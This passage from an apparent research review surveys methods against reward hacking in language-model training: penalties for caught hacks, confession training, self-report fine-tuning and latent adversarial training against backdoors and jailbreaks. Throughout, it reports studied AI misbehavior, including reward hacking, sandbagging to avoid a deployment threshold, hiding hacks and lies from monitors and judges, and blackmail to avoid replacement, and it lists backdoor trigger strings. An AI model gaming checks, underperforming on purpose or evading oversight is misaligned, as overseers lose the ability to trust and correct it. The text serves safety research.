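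There is some evidence that a different response can reverse hacking at a later stage. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a Qwen3-4B model that hacked in 24.2% of its coding episodes. They had a reliable check, but it took too many resources to run on more than about a third of the passing episodes. They first checked groups where few attempts passed, because a hack gets its largest advantage there.

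Li and colleagues penalized caught hacks rather than only withholding the reward for passing. A passing program received 3.5, a well-formed failure 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5, which is as far below the reward for failure as a pass is above it. Suppose four of 16 attempts are hacks and the other 12 are well-formed failures. If the caught hacks received 0.5, all 16 rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. Giving them −2.5 exactly reverses the advantages all 16 attempts would have had if the hacks had passed, so training pushes the model away from the hacks as strongly as it would have pushed it towards them.

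Hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. Applying the same penalty but running the check on randomly chosen groups or episodes left the hacking rate between 36% and 56%. The loophole stayed open in these runs, so hacking fell because the model's behavior changed. But the model started with a much lower hacking rate than in the failed rescue, and Li and colleagues assume that the check is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the model's behavior. With a fallible check, a penalty that strong would again give the model an incentive to hide its hacking.

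Lu and colleagues also tried this approach from the start of training, with 12,160 checks against the ground truth. Cumulative hacking was 0.17% and Pass@8 was 40.0%, about the same as leaving flagged episodes out. Online repair achieved a higher Pass@8 without access to the ground truth, although it used reference solutions.

### How much rests on single runs

The Tencent researchers compared Pass@8 under repair with copying against two alternatives, and report a p-value of 0.015 for the difference from the execution-based penalty and 0.043 for the difference from leaving flagged episodes out. These p-values account for chance in the choice of test tasks but not for chance in training, because every run used the same random seed. Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs varied, so this is a serious gap, at least for claims about when hacking starts to rise quickly.

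The pattern across runs is more persuasive than the p-values. Five versions of online repair with no delay or a short one had Pass@8 scores between 44.2% and 46.7%, while the four successful runs with penalties, screening or ground-truth checks scored between 38.3% and 40.0%. The exception is online repair with a 50-step delay, which scored 39.2% despite very little hacking. The delay may have lowered the score, or separate runs may differ by several points by chance.

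The gain in skill may also be smaller where fewer tasks have loopholes. All 256 training tasks were exploitable by design, and the model had already been given demonstrations of hacking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed results on new problems by only 0.20 points.

The study is a preprint about a model with 4 billion parameters that edits Python repositories in a single turn. The repair agent had eight times as many parameters, and a developer training a frontier model may have no larger model to do the repairs. The tasks came in families with shared weaknesses, which made it easy to copy a fix from one task to another. Exploits can occur in more places when an agent works over many turns with databases or outside services, and Lu and colleagues expect that tracing them would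 require operating-system-level monitoring.

Developers with far larger training runs already struggle to keep up with loopholes. According to Deng and colleagues, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. Online repair could shorten the time between finding a loophole and closing it, but only for exploits the detector can recognize from what the code does.

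## Rewarding the model for reporting its own violations

A model that used an exploit may be able to identify it more easily than an outside detector can, because the model can draw on its own reasoning and activations as well as the finished work. Several teams have therefore trained models to report their own violations. In OpenAI's version, called confession training, the model writes a report on its answer and receives a separate reward for the report's honesty.

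### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model answers a request as usual, then receives a system message with instructions to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate model, the confession judge, scores the report for completeness and accuracy.

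That score applies only to the report, and the answer keeps its own reward. In the earlier group of three honest failures and one successful exploit, the exploit would still get an advantage of +1.73, whether the model later admitted or denied it. The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter says OpenAI added the confession step 25% of the time.

The confession judge doesn't need a reliable label showing whether the model broke a rule, so developers can use confessions in ordinary training environments, including ones where nobody can check for misbehavior directly. OpenAI points out that a developer with a reliable label could simply penalise the violation. The method reveals misbehavior but doesn't prevent it, and the trial used relatively little computing power and data.

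### Why honesty might earn more

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained. They accept that a model could learn to fool the confession judge, but argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

In their example, a model faces a hard programming task. An honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the verifier, so hacking earns five times as much on average. The model then has to report on what it did. If a false report fools the judge with probability f and the judge verifies a true confession with probability c, honesty earns more when

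c > f.

If false reports succeed half the time, honest reporting earns more reward once the judge verifies more than half of true confessions. Verifying a confession should be much easier than solving the original task. A model that hacked the tests on purpose can show how it did so, and the judge only has to confirm that one claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. More blatant violations should be easier to prove.

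However, f can rise during training. A model could discover a kind of denial that the confession judge nearly always accepts, just as Cundy and Gleave's model learned to tell lies that their probe missed.

Training is less likely to reinforce a false report if honest reports already succeed often, because each report's reward is compared with the others in its group. If three true reports and one false one all satisfy the judge, every advantage is zero, so the false report isn't reinforced. This protection is weaker for violations that are hard to explain, because few honest reports about them succeed.

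Testing the judge beforehand doesn't reliably show whether it will be exploited during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models trained against language-model judges, cites an experiment in which a judge that failed many fixed tests was not exploited during reinforcement learning, but a more accurate judge derived from it was.

A model could also confess to minor faults and leave out the serious one. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering that the report leaves out, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and rejecting the report. If an accepted report gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, the model averages 0.999 by leaving out the tampering and 0.95 by disclosing it.

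A developer could add a bonus, B, for accurately reporting a serious violation. Disclosure would then earn 0.95 × (1 + B), so a bonus of just over 0.05 would be enough. But if the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about 4. At that size, inventing a serious violation would raise the model's expected reward whenever the judge accepted the invention more than 20% of the time. A more capable judge is therefore a better remedy than a larger bonus. OpenAI's researchers have discussed giving the judge more computing power than the model it assesses.

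### An experiment with a weak judge

Barak and colleagues tested their argument with a judge that was easy to fool. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The same judge scored both the answers and the confessions.

During training, the model learned to write non-compliant answers that the judge accepted, so the judge caught a shrinking share of the violations. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted to nearly 100% of its violations.

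The argument predicts this pattern, since a judge that can't find a counting error may still be able to confirm one when the model points it out. But the experiment covers one narrow task with an unusually clear rule. The team also didn't repeat the training without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. Using an exploit many times might by itself make a model better at recognizing it.

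### Confessions before and after training

OpenAI tested the trial model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as hacking, scheming and inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke an instruction. It would be one in ten if the model did so in 44% of cases, and four in ten if it did so in 11%.

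Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. For each evaluation, a separate judge used a definition of the bad behavior to sort the confessions into five categories, depending on whether the model linked the behavior to a specific objective it had failed, mentioned the behavior elsewhere in the report, expressed uncertainty about whether it had occurred, left it out, or denied it. Only the first category counted as a good confession when the behavior had occurred, while leaving it out and denying it were both correct when it hadn't.

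Training changed little in the cases without bad behavior, where the model was already mostly right. In the cases with bad behavior, the trained model more often linked the behavior to a failed objective and less often said it was unsure. Using a separate judge with its own definition makes it less likely that the model merely learned the training judge's preferences. But the trained model may simply have written longer and more thorough reports, which would have given it more chances to mention the relevant fault.

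After confession training, fewer of the model's reports counted as full confessions on an evaluation of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In this test, the model learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. The researchers read the failures and found that most were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

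Whether this is a real regression depends partly on how the violation is defined. The model confessed to giving wrong answers, but if the violation was giving wrong answers in order to be deployed, it left out the most important part. Confessions seem better at showing what a model did than why. A developer can test the motive separately by running the same task without the deployment threat and checking whether the score rises. This test is worth running before using confession training widely, because a method that improved reports of reward hacking but made models less open about their motives could look successful on most evaluations.

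### Confessions compared with the chain of thought

A developer who can read the model's chain of thought might not need a confession. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the chain of thought, the confession or both, and measured how well it detected some properties of the model's behavior. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, but in others confessions improved its score. Some of the tests were a poor match for confessions because they measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, and a model would not necessarily report that as a violation.

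The two sources also have different weaknesses. A confession has a fixed structure, so a model may answer every question honestly and still omit a problem nobody thought to ask about. The chain of thought can reveal such problems, but only while the model writes its reasoning readably. Confessions worked even when the model answered without a chain of thought, so they would be useful if future models reason less legibly. When a developer has access to both, there is little downside to reading both.

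### Failing to notice and lying

A false report can mean that the model is hiding a violation or that it never noticed one. Rewarding honesty directly addresses the first problem, but the second calls for better checking. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions in its trial to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognized.

This is reassuring about the trained model but weakens the case that training made it more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions among its errors then either. There was little lying to correct, so the improvement probably came mostly from more careful reports. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the method would work on a model that deliberately hides something.

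A small reproduction also suggests that the model's main difficulty is checking its own output. In a forum post that moderators rejected, Abhishu described training Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on a similar word-count task. The model's confessions became more honest during training. When the prompt made it count each word before reporting, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared, and larger models were more likely to count without being told to.

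Abhishu also tested the confessions under system prompts that pressed the model to appear compliant. Honesty held up under mild and strong pressure but fell to about 3% under an explicit jailbreak, a prompt written to override the model's training. The post is weak evidence about the original method because the prompt introduced the exploit, so the model didn't discover it during training, and because the reward for confessions came from exact word counts instead of a fallible judge.

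### Models that lie before the training

A stronger test starts with a model that lies when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about factual questions. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it then answered honestly when asked whether its previous response was true. They call this self-report fine-tuning. It trains the model to imitate examples, so there is no judge the model could learn to fool.

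They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and a system prompt that told it to keep the objective secret. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The trained model's answers identified the cases with a hidden objective almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The trained model remained as able as the original to carry out hidden objectives and evade a monitor.

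Most of the transfer from simple factual errors to hidden objectives disappeared when Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as part of the conversation. The model already judged its previous answers correctly about 99% of the time, so this training had little dishonesty to correct. Training it to give wrong answers, without the admissions, lowered that accuracy to 72%. The full method may therefore work because it creates some dishonesty and then trains the model out of it.

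In another experiment, the researchers chose difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, and presumably believed it. Training the model to correctly call those answers false mostly eliminated the transfer to hidden objectives. Training it to report what it believed restored much of the transfer, even though the reports were wrong. A confession judge that rewards only correct reports may therefore teach the model little about honesty when the model is sincerely mistaken.

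The method also made the model less likely to follow system instructions over conflicting user requests, which it did 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the confessions may therefore reflect weaker obedience to the instruction to keep the secret. All the hidden objectives came from the prompt, so the results may not carry over to goals that a model acquires in training and can't necessarily describe.

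In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to fix another side effect, wrong answers to factual questions. A model trained with a version of the original method gave wrong answers to 48% of the questions that the base model could answer, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Using the model's own mistakes as the wrong answers in training reduced this to 11%, but also removed much of the benefit. When the system prompt told the model to conceal its mistakes, the original method produced a confession rate 48 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The difference was only 5 points with the modified method, the same as for the untrained model. For now, self-report fine-tuning is more suitable for a separate copy of the model that answers questions about the original's transcripts. Li and colleagues found that such a copy was less effective but still much better than questioning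 the original.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested methods for increasing honesty in models that say things they believe to be false. Training on general examples of honest behavior and prompting for honesty worked best. The training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five test settings. They also tried training the model to be truthful in a marked part of its output while it lied elsewhere. None of these attempts worked better than making the model more honest in general, and the model repeated its lies in the marked part.

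That result raises doubts about the idea behind confessions, which is that a model can learn to always tell the truth in one kind of output. The OpenAI trial used reinforcement learning on a more capable model, so it might still succeed where the smaller experiments failed. Testing this would require a setting in which the model lies in its confessions before training begins.

### Reporting during the task

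Models can also learn to report a violation while they commit it. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they secretly worked on a hidden task. They inserted a report next to each action that served the hidden task, then trained the model to imitate the edited episodes. The training data came from 45 artificial environments and contained about 400 pairs of episodes per model.

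In 15 new environments, the share of attempts in which the agent completed the hidden task undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents made almost no false reports on harmless tasks. Reporting also carried over to scenarios where nobody had told the agent to misbehave, such as one where it could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it.

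This method isn't meant to change the model's goals or make it honest in general, which helps limit side effects. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to ignore harmful hidden instructions. It also learned to ignore harmless system instructions, following them 4% of the time, down from 97%.

Self-reports and outside detectors caught different attacks. A strong monitor, set to flag 5% of honest episodes, missed 38 to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported themselves. When the researchers searched for prompts that would defeat each defense, neither was sufficient alone, but combining them gave the lowest rate of undetected attacks. Because the model learned to report by imitation, this training did not reward it for avoiding reports. Later reinforcement learning could, if reporting lowered the model's task reward.

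Developers can separate reporting further by giving it its own weights. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), Dietz, Poletaev and colleagues trained an honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can switch on after the main model has finished. They report 96% accuracy at detecting reward hacks in a model trained to resist such detection. The adapter is off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behavior. They contrast this with confessions, which use the same weights as the answers, so training one might affect the other even when their rewards are separate.

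### Whether rewarding reports selects for concealment

In confession training, the reward for an answer does not depend on what the model later reports about it. The training therefore adds no direct incentive to disguise misbehavior in the answer or the chain of thought, unlike a penalty based on a detector that reads them. But exploits also keep their full reward, so the model has no new reason to stop using them, and the developer still has to fix the task or respond in some other way.

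Rewarding confessions shifts the training pressure to the report. The judge that scores confessions is itself a detector, and if it consistently misses a certain kind of violation, the model could learn to leave that kind out. Fine-tuning the judge may not make it reliable. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies by open-source models. On lies from unfamiliar settings, these detectors barely beat ones that had only been prompted, and larger prompted models often did better than the fine-tuned detectors.

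Penalizing the model for what it confesses can reverse the incentive to be honest. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its report, and the judge accepts 90% of true confessions and 50% of false denials. The average reward is then 0.9 for a true confession and 0.5 for a denial. If the developer also subtracts 0.5 for each admission and applies the combined reward to the whole episode, the average for a true confession falls to 0.4, and training would favor denial.

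Penalizing only the answer would avoid this direct effect on the report. But it would favor answers whose violations the report tends to miss, either because they are subtle or because the answer obscures them. The ML Safety Newsletter similarly warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train bad behavior away. Using confessions to choose between training runs creates a weaker version of this pressure, as does fixing only the loopholes that the model reports.

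A deeper objection appeared in the discussion of the post by Barak and colleagues. When a violation is hard for a person to notice, a model might report only what a person would have seen. It could do this without intending to deceive, because language models learn in large part by predicting what people would write. The judge would then have to decide whether a report that "nothing serious went wrong" is true, which can be as hard as checking the original answer. On this view, confessions help with blatant hacks but much less with subtle sabotage or with models far more capable than their judges.

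A model rewarded for reporting its own violations might learn to report only those the judge can detect. But the model rarely knows exactly what the judge can detect, so a full confession is the safer choice. Developers can strengthen this incentive by planting subtle violations they already know about and rewarding the model for reporting them. This works only to the extent that the model also reports violations nobody planted, and a capable model might recognize the planted ones. The risk of selective reporting therefore limits how much developers can trust a report that lists no violations, but it doesn't make admissions less useful.

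### False confessions

An admission can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about traits they had not been trained to have. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of these traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in response to 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in response to at most 2.5%. If 1% of training episodes contained a violation and the model confessed to 90% of them, a false-confession rate of 2.5% would make only 27% of its confessions correct. At a rate of 20%, only 4% would be correct.

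Detail isn't a reliable sign that a confession is true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no planted flaw that still produced a specific, alarming confession, with details that depended largely on the question. Confession rates also varied greatly with the flaw and the wording of the question. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that the best prompt for getting a model to judge its own truthfulness varied by model. A developer should therefore ask in several ways, put the same questions to a model known to lack the flaw, and verify an admission before acting on it.

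### Rewarding reports of exploitable tasks

A confession comes after the exploit has earned its reward. Another proposal, so far untested, would reward the model for reporting the loophole instead of exploiting it. During training, the model could use a tool to report that a task is exploitable and explain how. If reviewers accepted the report, the model would earn slightly more than it would for passing the task, perhaps 110% of the normal reward.

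Suppose passing earns 1, reviewers accept a true report with probability a, and a separate check catches the exploit with probability p and withholds its reward. Reporting pays more than exploiting when

1.1 × a > 1 − p.

If the exploit is never caught, reviewers have to accept at least 91% of true reports. If it is caught 30% of the time, they only have to accept 64%. Better detection can therefore partly make up for worse reviewing, and vice versa.

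Even when reporting an exploit earns more than exploiting the task silently, training may not favor it strongly at first. If a group contains two honest failures, one exploit and one accepted report, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1.1. The report gets an advantage of about +1.09 and the exploit gets +0.90, so both become more common. The gap widens once honest failures become rare. In a group of two exploits and two accepted reports, the reports get +1 and the exploits get −1. Repairing the task after the first accepted report would end the exploit's advantage sooner.

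The bonus also gives the model an incentive to invent loopholes. On a secure task that the model can solve 20% of the time, a false report has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the task if reviewers accept it more than about 18% of the time. The proposal therefore requires the model to prove the loophole with two short submissions that should both fail and that differ only in the exploit. If only the one with the exploit passes, the loophole is probably real. Running both submissions is important because the judge in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* was often wrong about whether a test blocked an exploit.

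Reviewers would still have to decide whether both submissions deserve to fail, which is hard when a task has no clear right answer. Under the proposal, several language models make that decision and a human security expert confirms it. The proposal also mixes in tasks believed to be secure, to catch models that report too much, and tasks with planted loopholes, to catch models that exploit them without reporting them. If reviewers occasionally reject a report, the model tries the task again without the option to report.

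Compared with confession training, this gives the model a reason to give up an exploit as well as disclose it. The model has no such reason when reviewers would not recognize the exploit, and severe penalties on the planted tasks would bring back the usual pressure to avoid detection. Training a model to look for loopholes could also make it better at exploiting them when reporting is not rewarded.

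## Latent adversarial training on internal activations

A model may behave well in training and testing but still misbehave on an input that nobody thought to try. Penalties, repairs and confessions do little to prevent this, because they act on tasks the developer already has. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead disturbs the model's internal activations until the model misbehaves, then changes its parameters so that it behaves well despite the disturbance.

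### From searching inputs to searching activations

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and then trains the model on them. It works only for failures the search can find, and it can backfire. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which adversarial training taught models with deliberately planted deceptive behavior to conceal the behavior better without removing it.

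*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier posts on the idea by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and by Adam Jermyn in 2022. Hubinger called his version relaxed adversarial training because the search no longer has to produce a real input. It can set the activations directly, including to values that no real input would produce. Researchers had also trained image models against disturbed activations since at least 2018, mainly because this took less computation than other ways of protecting them from small changes to the image.

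Latent adversarial training searches a model's activations because the model gradually turns its input into more compact and abstract representations. Developers may be unable to guess the exact words that trigger a hidden behavior, but a fairly small change in the activations might have the same effect. Casper and colleagues use these changes as a stand-in for inputs that developers can't foresee. They aren't trying to protect the model from someone who can tamper with its activations.

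### The objective and one training step

Casper and colleagues treat the model as two parts. The first, f, turns a prompt into activations at a chosen layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into output. The objective is

min over θ of the sum over i of [max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)].

θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ is a prompt, and yᵢ is the completion the developer wants. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives yᵢ a low probability. The disturbance δᵢ is a list of numbers added to the activations, ‖δᵢ‖ is its length, and ε is the limit on that length. Training finds the most damaging disturbance within that limit (the inner maximum) and adjusts θ to make the model withstand it (the outer minimum).

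One training step has four parts:

1. In a clean pass, the software runs the prompt through the first part of the model and records the activations.
2. In the inner search, it keeps the parameters fixed and moves δ in the direction that raises the loss most steeply. If δ becomes longer than ε, the software shrinks it back to the limit. It repeats this several times, a procedure known as projected gradient descent.
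3. In the outer update, it keeps δ fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss under the disturbance.
4. To preserve ordinary ability, many versions also train on harmless prompts with no disturbance.

If a hidden trigger changes the activations by no more than ε, the loss under the trigger can't exceed the loss under the worst disturbance within that bound. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore limits how badly the model can behave when the trigger appears. The relaxation doesn't fully guarantee this limit, because the search finds only an approximate worst case and a trigger may change the activations by more than ε.

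### Untargeted and targeted disturbances

Casper and colleagues used the untargeted form of LAT, in which the search only tries to make the desired completion less likely. Any failure will do, including nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for cases where the developer knows roughly what the bad behavior looks like. Each prompt comes with a good completion and a bad one. In the version for harmful requests, the search minimizes

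search loss = −log P(bad) − log(1 − P(good)),

and the update then minimizes the reverse,

training loss = −log P(good) − log(1 − P(bad)),

where the software computes both probabilities with the disturbance in place.

Suppose each completion is a single word, and the undisturbed model gives the good one a probability of 95% and the bad one 1%. The training loss is then only about 0.06, so ordinary training on this example would change the model very little. If the search finds a disturbance that changes the probabilities to 30% and 60%, the loss rises to about 2.1, and training can change the model more, even though it already behaved well on this prompt without the disturbance.

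Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed the activations only at prompt positions, because the search and the update push towards different completions. They got better results from several layers than from one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound. To preserve ordinary ability, they either trained the model on good answers to harmless requests or used a KL penalty to keep its answers close to the original model's, which generally worked better.

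### Where flagged transcripts could fit in

Confirmed cases of flagged misbehavior could supply the examples for targeted LAT. The prompt would be the transcript before the misbehavior, the bad completion would be the misbehavior itself, and the good completion would be an honest continuation. For example, if the model edited the tests in a coding task, the good completion might repair the program instead.

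Both completions need checking. A false flag would label honest work as bad, and training would then push the model away from it. Treating unflagged attempts as good would be worse, because some may be exploits the detector missed. The reference solutions and execution checks described earlier are safer sources of good completions.

If the chain of thought in the bad completion includes a candid statement that the model intends to change the tests, the training loss makes that statement less likely as well as the act. This could discourage candid reasoning, much as a penalty on the chain of thought does. A developer could reduce the risk by computing the loss only on the actions and treating the reasoning as part of the context, but training could still affect the reasoning because the same parameters produce both.

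This use of LAT is still a proposal. The published experiments on language models mostly involve short exchanges or passages of text. An agent's transcript can be many turns long, and the first sign of cheating may appear well before the act that earns the reward.

### The first tests on unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They then trained the models further on clean data using LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or random disturbances of the same size as LAT's. None of this training used the triggers. For text, ordinary adversarial training disturbed the embeddings, the numbers that represent the words at the model's input, because searching over words directly is hard.

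On images, the team tested 18 kinds of attack not used in training and eight backdoors. They measured the trade-off between normal accuracy and robustness across many versions of each model. LAT improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% more for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image. On a classifier of text about injuries, LAT's advantage was about 1% for both human-written attacks and backdoors.

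The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, along with eight backdoors, and then on desirable examples alone. LAT removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training did with one dataset but worse with the other, even though the backdoors were the same. Each of the three methods, including LAT, made a backdoor stronger in some configurations. The researchers also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, sensitive to the choice of layer, and hard to configure because the size of a disturbance has no clear meaning.

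### Jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested targeted LAT on jailbreaks. They trained Llama-3-8B-instruct to refuse harmful requests, either with ordinary refusal training or with disturbances to both the embeddings and the deeper layers. Across six kinds of attack, the average success rate was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training, and 1.8% after training with the disturbances. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 63.9% after ordinary refusal training and 61.3% after training with the disturbances.

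This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LAT, because the better model also had disturbed embeddings. The experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat did include a version with disturbed embeddings alone, but no attack succeeded against it more than 4.3% of the time, so LAT had little left to improve. LAT took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while a method that searches for real attack prompts took over 6,500 times as much as ordinary refusal training. The targeted form of LAT worked much better than the untargeted form against two of the attacks and about as well or slightly better against most of the others.

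The backdoor experiments are closer to the problem of hidden misbehavior. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another team had trained to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret trigger. They trained these models using DPO on pairs of good and bad answers, with and without LAT. They assumed the developer knew neither the trigger nor the exact form of the harmful answers, so the bad answers came from a separate dataset of harmful text. The table shows safety scores from a rating model for four of the five backdoors, where higher is better.

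| Trigger | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left much of the harmful behavior in place, and it strengthened the fifth backdoor. Adding LAT helped in all five cases and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. This is the best evidence that disturbed activations can stand in for a trigger that the developer doesn't know.

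LAT seems to have weakened the hidden backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, but their results don't support their suggestion that it solves the problem. After LAT, answers to prompts with the trigger still scored 1.1 to 3.9 points lower than answers to prompts without it, so the trigger seems to have kept some of its effect, most clearly in the "ILoveAppleJuice" model. The harmful behavior was also fairly easy to describe, since the models gave dangerous help when they should have refused. A developer who has no examples resembling the hidden behavior can't set up targeted LAT this way.

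In the third set of experiments, the team tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge of biology and cyber attacks. The original model answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. One unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it further to 26.9%. The team then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. The scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across the biology and cyber experiments, retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

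So even after LAT, much of the knowledge was still recoverable. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results support, but don't confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind a behavior. Suppressing a behavior may be enough if the model will only answer users. It is less reassuring if the developer plans more reinforcement learning, which could reward the behavior again.

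### Later tests and the cost to ordinary ability

The most informative recent comparison is *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026), which compares its own defense, CC-Delta, with LAT and other defenses on four models and 12 kinds of jailbreak. CC-Delta uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It finds the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then shifts them back while the model writes its answer.

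LAT ran for 500 steps on each model, with 16 rounds of inner search per disturbance. Disturbances were bounded at 6.0 and applied to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16 and 24. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score, and utility is the average of scores for fluency, knowledge and instruction following. CC-Delta's strength is adjustable, and its figures come from the safest setting that lowered none of the three utility scores by more than ten points.

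| Model | Safety before and after LAT | Utility before and after LAT | Instruction following before and after LAT | Safety with CC-Delta | Utility with CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 74.2 → 65.5 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 84.4 → 60.8 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 70.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.2 → 35.9 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
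| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 83.1 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 70.4 | 79.5 |

LAT made every model much safer, but the loss of capability ranged from small to severe. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it beat this setting of CC-Delta on both safety and utility. On Llama-3.1-8B, it nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then mostly failed to follow instructions. The same model's MMLU score, which measures knowledge, fell much less, from 68.2 to 58.7, so checking only MMLU, as many of the earlier experiments did, would have underestimated the damage. For an agent, which has to carry out long and specific instructions, losing the ability to follow them would matter more than the gain in safety.

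LAT may be able to perform better than these figures suggest. The team used the same bound for all four models, although a disturbance of a given length can be mild for one model and severe for another. They also didn't vary LAT's strength as they did for CC-Delta, so each model has only one LAT result. Their stated objective has no separate term for ordinary ability, though they say they followed the original training procedure. A developer would probably get better results by tuning the bound for each model and including instruction following among the scores to protect.

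*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) used gentler settings to stop three small models from leaking private information. The bound on the disturbance was 2.0, with eight rounds of inner search and 60 training steps. The loss combined terms for giving the safe answer without a disturbance, avoiding the leak under the disturbance, and answering harmless prompts well, plus a KL penalty. The software also stopped lowering the probability of any word of the leak whose log-probability was already below −5 (a probability of about 0.7%), which limits how much training goes into suppressing words the model is already unlikely to write.

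Other recent work changes the training examples or reduces the compute required. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier LAT studies used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 to 200,000 harmless ones. It instead uses 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mention harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the method as a search that pushes the model towards agreeing with an undesirable statement, followed by an update that trains it to disagree. If broad traits such as honesty could be strengthened this way, a developer would not need a transcript of every kind of cheating. However, a model that learns to disagree with a statement about dishonesty may still tamper with the tests in a coding task. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*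 (2026) proposes a version of LAT that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

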